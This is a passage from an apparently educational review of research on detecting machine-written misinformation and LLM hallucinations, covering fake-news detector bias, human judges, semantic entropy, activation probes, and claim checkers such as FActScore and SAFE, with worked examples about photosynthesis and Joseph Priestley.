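On politics and COVID-19, GPT-4 caught fewer of ChatGPT's versions than of the human-written items. On entertainment it caught slightly more of ChatGPT's versions, but it missed almost everything on that topic, so its detection rate could hardly have fallen. By contrast, one of the smaller Llama 2 models caught 19.8 percent of the human-written items on COVID-19 and 34.9 percent of the expanded articles. Chen and Shu conclude that machine-written misinformation "can be harder" to detect, though in these results it was not always harder.

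The prompt affected detection at least as much as the style of the text did. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, it caught 53.6 percent of the political rewrites, more than the 48.6 percent of the original stories it had caught when answering directly.

### What a catch rate can't show

All the texts that Chen and Shu compared, both generated and human-written, were false. The scores therefore measure only the percentage of false texts that were identified as false (100 percent minus the false negative rate), so a judge who called every item false would have scored 100 percent.

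This also affects the comparison between styles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector flags 49 of 100 false articles and 20 of 100 true ones. ChatGPT then rewrites all 200 in a calm, serious tone, and the detector flags 35 of the false articles and 6 of the true ones. Its catch rate and false positive rate have both dropped by 14 points, and the share of its flags that are correct has risen from 71 to 85 percent. The calmer style has made the detector flag fewer articles without making it worse at telling true from false. The 2023 results don't rule out that something similar happened. Testing for it would have required true articles in the same styles.

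The human scores have the same problem. Evaluators caught 40.7 percent of human-written false news, which is worse than a coin toss. They evidently believed most of what they read, and might have done very well on true articles.

There were also only ten human judges, and their catch rates for human-written items ranged from 29 to 56 percent. Each judged about 650 items, which is a lot of news to read attentively. Neither the people nor the models looked anything up, so the 9.6 and 10 percent figures describe judgement from the text alone. A quick search might have exposed many of the hallucinated events.

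### Detectors that learn to recognise the writer

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, did include true articles in ChatGPT's wording. They used ten trained detectors built from small language models such as RoBERTa. The training articles were true and false news written by people, and false news written by ChatGPT.

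Su, Zhuo and colleagues at first got results that looked like the opposite of Chen and Shu's. On entertainment news, the large version of RoBERTa detected 99.9 percent of ChatGPT's false articles but only 78.0 percent of human-written ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, however, the detector classified only 24.2 percent of them as true. Every ChatGPT text in its training data had been false, so it had apparently learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood. After the researchers added paraphrased true news to the training data, it classified 90.7 percent of the paraphrased true articles as true, and the share of human-written false articles it detected rose from 78.0 to 84.5 percent.

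The bias can also run in the other direction. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) varied the mix of training articles and measured accuracy separately for each kind of text. These are the results for the large RoBERTa on entertainment news.

| Training articles | True, by people | True, by ChatGPT | False, by people | False, by ChatGPT |
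|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by people | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| ChatGPT wrote a third of the false ones | 77.3% | 21.5% | 80.4% | 99.6% |
| ChatGPT wrote half of the true ones | 75.9% | 97.2% | 79.9% | 20.4% |
| ChatGPT wrote half of both | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |

When only the false training articles included ChatGPT's writing, the detector labeled most of what ChatGPT wrote as false, whether or not it was true. When only the true training articles included ChatGPT's writing, the detector labeled nearly all of what ChatGPT wrote as true, including four out of five falsehoods. In both cases, it was classifying text partly by who wrote it.

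Su, Cardie and Nakov tested ten detectors trained only on human writing. These are the most relevant to Chen and Shu's question because they were not trained on ChatGPT's text. Eight of the ten caught a larger share of ChatGPT's false articles than of those written by people. The large RoBERTa model also accepted 79.9 percent of ChatGPT's true articles as true, so it was not simply flagging all machine-written text. At least for this kind of news and detector, ChatGPT's misinformation was not harder to spot.

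However, the result generalizes poorly to political news, where the same RoBERTa labeled only 31.4 percent of true articles by people as true, down from 83.7 percent. The political set is small, and its true articles are far longer than its false ones. This difference may have caused errors because the detector was trained on entertainment stories of similar length.

The way someone makes false articles also affects how hard they are to spot. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) describes detectors that confused machine-written false articles with genuine news, apparently because these articles resembled genuine news more than human-written fakes did. A false article will look real if it was made by changing a few details of a genuine one.

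Training on varied styles helps models avoid these shortcuts. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), language models became less sensitive to style when they were trained on both reliable-looking and unreliable-looking versions of the same articles. Su, Zhuo and colleagues' paraphrases work the same way, because a style that appears with both true and false content is no longer a useful clue.

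Authorship is also a poor clue in practice. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran AI-text detectors on social media posts that matched fact-checked claims. The detectors labeled 0.93 percent of the posts from 2021 as machine-written, and 1.85 percent of those from 2023. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the earlier figure probably includes many false alarms and texts from older tools such as translation software. The detectors also missed about half of the machine-written texts in some benchmarks, so the real share in 2023 could be higher.

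Macko and colleagues ran detectors on a separate collection of articles about US elections and identified 3.27 percent of the false articles and 2.61 percent of the true ones as machine-written. Someone who used those detectors to filter out misinformation would have missed almost 97 percent of it.

### Newer models as detectors

Language models have become much better at this task since 2023. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tests them on machine-written false news made in six ways. For each of the four models below, articles expanded from a false statement were the easiest, and articles with a minor misrepresentation were the hardest or tied for hardest.

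| Model | Caught, expanded from a false statement | Caught, minor misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 55.2% |

The older models missed nearly all the minor misrepresentations, and the newer ones caught about half. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and OpenAI has released several successors, so today's best models may do better. The gap between the columns is a bad sign for learners, though, because ChatGPT's errors are more often like those in the second column, with one wrong detail in an otherwise sound text. These figures are again only catch rates, so they don't measure how often the models wrongly flag accurate text.

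Web search, which Chen and Shu's detectors lacked, does not fully solve the problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compares 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on thousands of claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Some models relied on what they had learned in training, some could reason at length or search the web, and some received evidence selected for them. The paper concludes that even models with reasoning and search need selected evidence to check political claims reliably. Verdicts on such claims often depend on context, so search might help more with a textbook fact like the source of oxygen.

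### JudgeGPT: what readers believe about origin and truth

Chen and Shu's evaluators judged only whether each text was factual. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also asked readers to judge whether a human or a machine wrote it. On their website, JudgeGPT, participants read short news texts and moved one slider between "human" and "machine" and another between "legitimate" and "fake".

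The January 2026 paper covers 918 judgements by 154 people. On average, they rated human and machine texts about the same on both sliders, and the differences were not statistically significant. So they showed no sign of recognising machine text or of finding it less believable. Because this comparison groups the texts by who wrote them, it can't show how well readers separated true from false. With a sample this small, it could also have missed a real difference.

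In these results, GPT-4's texts averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), while the other models' averages ran from 0.44 to 0.58. Loth and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's fluency keeps readers from questioning where a text comes from. The gap did not appear in *Can Humans Tell?*, a larger report from that April (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), where the averages for all six models lay between 0.44 and 0.55 and did not differ significantly.

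The larger report gives a total of 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, but this is inconsistent with its stated minimum of five texts per participant, which would make at least 5,270 judgements. About 98 percent of the texts were machine-written. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgements concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest difference. The finding that people can't recognise machine text agrees with earlier studies that Loth and colleagues cite, but this experiment adds less support than its size suggests.

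People who said they were familiar with fake news judged both origin (r = 0.35) and truth (r = 0.29) more accurately. These correlations are moderate and don't show that teaching people about fake news would improve their judgement. Most participants were educated Europeans, so the results may not apply to schoolchildren.

Participants also improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and got worse after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. Chen and Shu's evaluators had about 650 items to judge. If they tired in the same way, their catch rates would have gone up, because every item was false. It is just as possible that they stopped reading closely and accepted items as true, which would have lowered their catch rates.

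### AI-TRAITS: how the style changes with the intended reader

*A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the style of machine-written disinformation depends on its audience, whereas studies of ChatGPT's "style" assume that it has a single one. The paper's dataset, AI-TRAITS, contains about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Eight language models wrote them from 324 false narratives, some for a general audience and most for one of 150 reader profiles that combined a country, a generation and a political orientation.

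Automatic classifiers found an average of 3.01 persuasion techniques in the general texts and 4.28 in those tailored to a reader, an increase of 42 percent. The average was highest for readers in India (5.52) and Brazil (5.01), and stayed below 4 for the other four countries. Tailored texts also named more people, places and organisations, with an average of 2.05 compared with 1.51 in the general texts.

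Leite, Arora and colleagues describe earlier work in which Heppell and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's false claims about the war in Ukraine tended to avoid specific names, used longer sentences and sounded more formal than human-written ones. Tailored text uses more names, which may make it harder for a detector that relies on missing names to identify the text as machine-written.

The researchers also counted words from psychological categories in the English texts. Tailored texts contained more words of belonging, such as "we" and "community" (effect size 0.64, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). Texts for baby boomers contained many more words about memory (1.02), and texts for Generation Z contained more internet slang (0.73). A detector trained on disinformation aimed at adults might therefore work less well on texts aimed at pupils.

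The extra persuasion could, however, make tailored disinformation easier to catch with detectors that look for persuasion, such as PCoT, but Leite, Arora and colleagues did not test this. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and their classifiers make mistakes, particularly about whether a text was tailored at all. They did not show the texts to readers, but they cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with almost 77,000 people. In that experiment, tailoring made a chatbot's arguments more persuasive, but adding more information could change minds even more. Students also normally get text from ChatGPT that is full of facts and free of slogans.

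## Semantic entropy and activation probes: detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

A detector that sees only the finished text is limited because a wrong date looks just like a right one. The model that wrote the text can provide more evidence. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so even someone who didn't know the real date could tell that at least two were wrong. Some detectors look for this kind of disagreement, while others look for signs of error in the numbers a model computes as it writes.

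### SelfCheckGPT: asking the same question again

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) detects likely errors by giving an LLM the same prompt several times and checking whether the answers agree. An LLM usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from candidates with different probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a fact appeared often in the training text, one candidate tends to be much more likely than the rest, and the answers agree. If it hardly appeared, many candidates are about equally likely, and the answers vary.

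The Cambridge researchers had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then write 20 more versions of each. ChatGPT answered whether each new version supported each sentence of the original passage. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If 4 of the 20 versions support a sentence, it scores 16/20, or 0.8.

Manakul and colleagues measured success with AUC-PR, roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the sentences, so guessing would score 73 percent. SelfCheckGPT scored 93 percent, and the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88 percent.

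It did much worse on the harder task of finding completely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, where it scored 53 percent, compared with 30 percent for guessing. The score rose to 65 percent when the researchers replaced the model's 20 versions with just the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Checking an average passage of eight sentences took 20 extra passages and 160 comparisons. With only four extra passages, though, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

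### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known version of this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They target confabulations, their term for false statements that are also arbitrary, meaning the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

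Answers can also vary without disagreeing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with one meaning, so a measure based on wording would exaggerate the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures only the variation in meaning, in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. The researchers had GPT-3.5 judge this.
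3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is low if most answers fall into one group and high if they are spread over many.

The formula is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version calculates P(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers that fell into the group. It needs only the text of the answers and works about as well.

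Suppose a student asks in which year Samuel Ruben and Martin Kamen published evidence that the oxygen from photosynthesis comes from water. In this invented example, seven of ten answers give 1941, two give 1939 and one gives 1937. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0, and ten different years would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

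The score applies to the question, not to any one answer. A student who received the correct year, 1941, would see the same 0.80 as a student who received 1937. A high score means that the answer needs checking, but it doesn't mean the answer is wrong or show which alternative is right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

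Some of the method's mistakes came from the grouping step. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998, both correct. Since the year doesn't imply the exact day, the software put these answers into different groups and wrongly flagged the question.

Longer answers need extra steps because a model may mention different facts each time it answers. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into separate claims and had an LLM write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software compared the new answers with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

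### Falsehoods that stay the same

Now suppose the student asks where the oxygen from photosynthesis comes from, and the model answers "carbon dioxide" ten times. All ten answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if the model had correctly answered "water" ten times. A model may well repeat a common misconception this consistently, because many people have written it down.

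Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect such errors. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, where a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. With four open models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

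The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected these errors because they don't vary. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more suspect than the errors and can push the AUROC below 0.5.

On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one sampled answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If that trend has continued in newer models, semantic entropy can catch a shrinking share of their errors.

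For students, it should work best on the arbitrary details, such as dates and references, that Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts models will get wrong. It is least useful for misconceptions about a subject's core ideas, which probably harm a student's understanding more.

Long answers may add another kind of steady error. Once a model has written that the wrong person made a discovery, it may invent a career for that person to match. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used four Qwen3 models to compare the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. The follow-on claims were nearly four times as numerous, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower.

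That ratio depends heavily on the smallest model, which produced six follow-on claims for every first one, while the largest of the four produced about two. Chakrabarti's comparison also covers only false claims, so it doesn't show whether semantic entropy still ranked follow-on claims above true ones. It does suggest that a fixed cut-off would miss more of the follow-on claims.

### Probes: reading the model's internal activity

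As an LLM processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as likely falsehood, from these numbers. It doesn't need repeated answers from the LLM, but it does need examples of true and false text for training.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag individual hallucinated details, such as names, dates and citations. They had open models write long answers to thousands of factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then picked out the details in each answer and searched the web for evidence on each one. It labelled each detail as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. Every token in a detail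 received that detail's label.

The labels contain mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. In another check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia text. Claude found 81 percent of them, but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. The probes' scores therefore measure agreement with an imperfect fact-checker.

The simplest probe reads the hidden state near the end of the model, about 95 percent of the way through its layers. It calculates

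p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results and b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

In a phrase such as "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last digits. Training therefore rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a false detail and low scores to all the tokens in a true detail. When the probe is in use, a detail's score is the highest score among its tokens.

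The model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay, and software can highlight a suspicious name as soon as the model writes it. By comparison, the researchers' version of semantic entropy needed ten alternative continuations for every detail.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the training has to limit that effect. The table gives each method's AUROC with Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of the two main models.

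| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The trivia scores are probably inflated, because that test kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. With the smaller Llama model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the simple probe on mathematics, scoring 0.85 to the probe's 0.84.

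Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, when a simple probe scored 0.687 and semantic entropy scored 0.790. But they trained their probe on only 400 examples per dataset, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 for their main models. Probes apparently need a lot of labelled data to outperform resampling.

In long factual answers, the stronger probe caught 72 percent of false details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of true ones. If 5 percent of details were false, just over a quarter of those it flagged would actually be false.

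Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as a token's score passed a threshold and having it say it didn't know. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted 76 percent and got 28 percent of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19 percent and got half of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from 212 to 96. They consider this loss too high for practical use.

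Their probes also have trouble with false connections between real things, which are harder to detect than invented names and references. The photosynthesis answer has this kind of error, since oxygen and carbon dioxide both belong in the explanation. A probe might still flag "carbon dioxide" there, because the labelling instructions count a real name as false if it is wrong in context.

Unlike semantic entropy, probes can detect some falsehoods that a model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues found that their probes did worse on these self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. The figures below are AUROC ranges across their four models and two sets of questions.

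| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same-set probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

For the last row, a second LLM read the first one's answer, and the researchers combined probes on both models. This helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A misconception common enough to appear in both models' training text would still be a problem.

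### The results from 2026

Some of the highest scores come from simple probes. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.952 with logistic regression, the same kind of formula as Obeso and colleagues' simple probe. Twelve more elaborate designs did no better. The researchers tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on paired examples. True and false text differed mainly along one direction in the hidden states, and when the researchers removed that direction, detection fell to chance.

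In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.997 on one set of questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on the hardest of the four sets. They also beat detectors that compare repeated answers. A nearly perfect score may reflect how easy the test was more than how well the probe would do on ordinary answers.

Scores were lower in a broader comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering for five of the detectors.

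| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, with a small model that looks for contradictions | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND, a probe trained without human labels | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

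Perplexity uses a model's token probabilities to measure how improbable its answer was. It needs only one answer, yet it beat semantic entropy on all four models. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to semantic entropy, because Li and colleagues used five answers per question instead of ten. SAPLMA had an advantage because they trained it on part of each dataset they tested it on.

Even so, these results give little reason to generate many answers to the same question when token probabilities are available. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, using a different score that combines the average and maximum uncertainty over the tokens of one answer. On eight sets of questions and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods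 that need several answers.

The best detector also changes with the task. On summaries of news articles, none of the 16 detectors in Li and colleagues' comparison scored above 0.70 with any of the four models. A detector that scores well on trivia may therefore not work when a student asks for a summary of a chapter.

### New subjects and reasoning models

A probe for students would have to work on subjects missing from its training data, and the evidence on this is mixed. Obeso and colleagues' probes did as well on medical answers as on the general factual questions they were trained on. Tan and colleagues' probes were less accurate when trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, particularly on self-consistent errors.

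*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Using five open models, the researchers trained classifiers to detect errors from the activity of selected neurons, which are individual units inside a model. They trained a classifier on each of six subject areas and tested it on all six. Performance consistently dropped on subjects the classifier had not been trained on, which suggests that signs of error differ between fields.

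Differences in training data may reconcile these results. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on long answers about many topics, while each neuron classifier was trained on a single field. Probes trained only on short trivia answers also scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A school that wanted a probe for biology would need one trained on varied, detailed explanations, and would still have to test it on biology.

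Reasoning models raise another difficulty because they write out many intermediate steps before answering. An error in one step can ruin an otherwise sound argument, or a later step can correct the error. Obeso and colleagues showed that a probe can transfer to worked mathematics solutions, but the Llama models they used were not reasoning models.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses probes that score each reasoning step separately. On three models, they improved AUROC by about 3 to 6 percent over a probe that averaged the hidden states. Errors in long reasoning evidently leave some trace, but we can't tell from a relative gain how many a probe would catch in practice. It is also unclear how far results from these open models apply to the much more capable models in ChatGPT.

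### Who can use these methods on ChatGPT

Anyone can resample a ChatGPT answer by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing the replies. Within a single chat, ChatGPT's earlier answers are part of its input, so it may repeat them. If it searches the web, replies from separate chats may also agree because they rely on the same page.

Checking a single date this way takes a few minutes. A full explanation takes much longer. If it contains eight claims, asking one question about each and getting three new answers per question would take 24 more requests. The student would also have to recognise when two answers mean the same thing, which is harder in an unfamiliar subject. Software can group the answers by meaning, but generating ten answers still takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

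Asking ChatGPT whether it is sure takes less effort but may not help much. Obeso and colleagues asked their Llama models whether particular sentences the models had just written contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences in long answers. Whether a chatbot's expressions of doubt help learners depends on how people react to them.

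Users and schools cannot run probes that read the hidden states of ChatGPT's models, because only OpenAI has access to those states. OpenAI could build a probe into ChatGPT and highlight doubtful details as they appear.

Outsiders can instead have an open model read ChatGPT's finished answer and put the probe on that model. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) found in *External Observers May See More Clearly* that a probe on such an observer could match or beat one on the writing model at locating where a hallucination starts, even when the observer was smaller. They tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and finding the exact starting point remained difficult. The best F1 score was 0.35 when detection used a model's own states.

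Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built an observer for a narrower task, checking whether the passages supplied with an answer support it. Their probe, which reads the observer models' hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on answers from six models, including closed ones such as GPT-4. The same observer models reached only 0.42 to 0.73 when asked directly whether the answers were supported, so their hidden states contained information that their replies did not.

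A teacher could use such a tool to compare ChatGPT's explanation of photosynthesis with a textbook chapter. But the probe gives one score for the whole answer, so it wouldn't show which sentence was unsupported. It was also less reliable for models that rarely made errors. Its F1 score was 0.40 for the two models that made unsupported statements in about 10 percent of their answers, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 across all six models.

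Without a textbook chapter, an observer model has to rely on what it learned in training. Obeso and colleagues' probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on another model's answers, but they did worse on text by larger models than on text by smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a small observer may not have learned enough to identify a larger model's correct statements as true. An open model used to check ChatGPT's answers could have the same problem and flag a correct but obscure fact because it never learned that fact.

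## FActScore and SAFE: checking each claim against sources

Claim checkers split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compare each claim with an encyclopedia or web pages. Because this evidence comes from outside the model, they can catch errors that the model repeats every time, which semantic entropy misses. They can also show the reader which statement is wrong, while Pastel only flags the whole text.

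### A biography checked in five steps

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for a short biography of Joseph Priestley, one of the discoverers of oxygen. An invented answer in ChatGPT's style might read:

> Joseph Priestley was born in 1733. In 1774, he made oxygen by heating mercuric oxide. He believed it was air without phlogiston. He published the discovery before anyone else. In 1794, he moved to the United States, and later died in Boston.

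Priestley died in Northumberland, Pennsylvania, so the last detail is false. The sentence about phlogiston is true. Like many chemists of the time, Priestley believed that burning released a substance of that name, although no such substance exists. The sentence about publication is true but misleading. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had made oxygen a few years before Priestley but published after him. A student who has never heard of Scheele will probably conclude that Priestley was the first to make it.

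A checker would process the biography like this:

1. Split it into atomic claims. An LLM usually does this. The last sentence becomes two claims, which makes six in total. The LLM may also shorten the third sentence to "It was air without phlogiston". Without "He believed", a true statement about Priestley turns into a false one about chemistry.
2. Make each claim understandable on its own. "He published the discovery before anyone else" becomes "Joseph Priestley published the discovery of oxygen before anyone else". In the shortened third claim, "it" becomes "oxygen".
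3. Retrieve evidence. The software searches the web, or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, for passages about each claim.
4. Judge support. An LLM reads the claim together with the passages and labels it as supported or not supported. Some checkers add a third label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle.
5. Combine the verdicts, usually by calculating the share of claims that have support.

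The table shows plausible results, not output from a real run.

| Claim after steps 1 and 2 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Priestley was born in 1733. | Encyclopedias give this year | Supported |
| Joseph Priestley made oxygen in 1774 by heating mercuric oxide. | Accounts of the experiment agree | Supported |
| Oxygen was air without phlogiston. | Phlogiston does not exist | Not supported |
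| Joseph Priestley published the discovery of oxygen before anyone else. | Priestley published in 1775, Scheele in 1777 | Supported |
| Joseph Priestley moved to the United States in 1794. | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Joseph Priestley died in Boston. | He died in Northumberland | Not supported |

Four of the six claims have support, so the biography scores 67 percent. Four of ChatGPT's six statements would also leave the student with a correct idea, but they are not the same four. The checker rejected the sound statement about phlogiston and accepted the misleading one about publication, and the two mistakes cancelled out in the score.

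Splitting may not often distort claims this badly. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that an LLM had split from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original answer, and another 13 (3.2 percent) made no sense without their context. Claims from a wider range of texts seem to have such problems more often. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from existing fact-checking benchmarks and had an LLM discard statements that nobody could verify as they stood, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." The LLM removed about 42 percent of the examples, though it may have been too strict.

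### FActScore: ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, established this way of scoring long answers. They chose atomic claims because whole sentences were too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

The researchers asked ChatGPT and two other systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. An LLM proposed a way to split each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared every claim with English Wikipedia. The score for one answer is

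FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

and a system's score is the average over all the questions it answered. Refusals don't count.

The formula assumes that anyone can tell whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet the first two conditions, which is why Min and colleagues chose them. The third is harder to accept, because a claim about Priestley's year of birth counts as much as a claim about who discovered oxygen.

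ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and 71.5 percent for Perplexity, which searches the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure, which fits the theory that models err most on facts they have rarely seen. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography. These figures describe the ChatGPT of early 2023.

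Two annotators independently labelled the same tenth of the data. They agreed on 90 percent of the labels for ChatGPT's claims, 96 percent for InstructGPT's and 88 percent for Perplexity's. Checking one biography cost about $4, or roughly 12 cents for each of the 35 claims in a typical ChatGPT biography.

To cut this cost, Min and colleagues built automatic versions. The table shows how each one scored ChatGPT's biographies.

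| Judge | Share of ChatGPT's claims judged supported |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 58.3% |
| ChatGPT, without sources | 90.1% |
| ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages | 65.1% |
| A small Llama model, with Wikipedia passages | 75.4% |
| The same Llama model, with passages and a second test of how well Wikipedia predicts the claim's words | 58.7% |

The paper reports an error below 2 percent, but no single version achieved this for all three systems. The estimate from the Llama model with the second test was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low for Perplexity.

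The error is also a difference between two totals, and a total can be right even when individual verdicts are wrong, as with Priestley's biography. ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages was better than the Llama version at judging single claims, but its total was further off because it mostly erred towards accepting unsupported claims, while the Llama version's mistakes cancelled out. A developer can use an accurate total to rank chatbots, but a student needs to know whether a specific claim is true, such as whether Priestley died in Boston.

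### SAFE: Google Search instead of Wikipedia

Wikipedia doesn't cover everything people ask chatbots about. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which looks for evidence with Google Search. An LLM splits the answer into claims, replaces vague references such as "he", and removes claims it considers irrelevant to the question. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it then runs up to five rounds of search for each remaining claim before giving a verdict. Later queries can build on earlier results, so a search for Priestley's death might lead to one for Northumberland.

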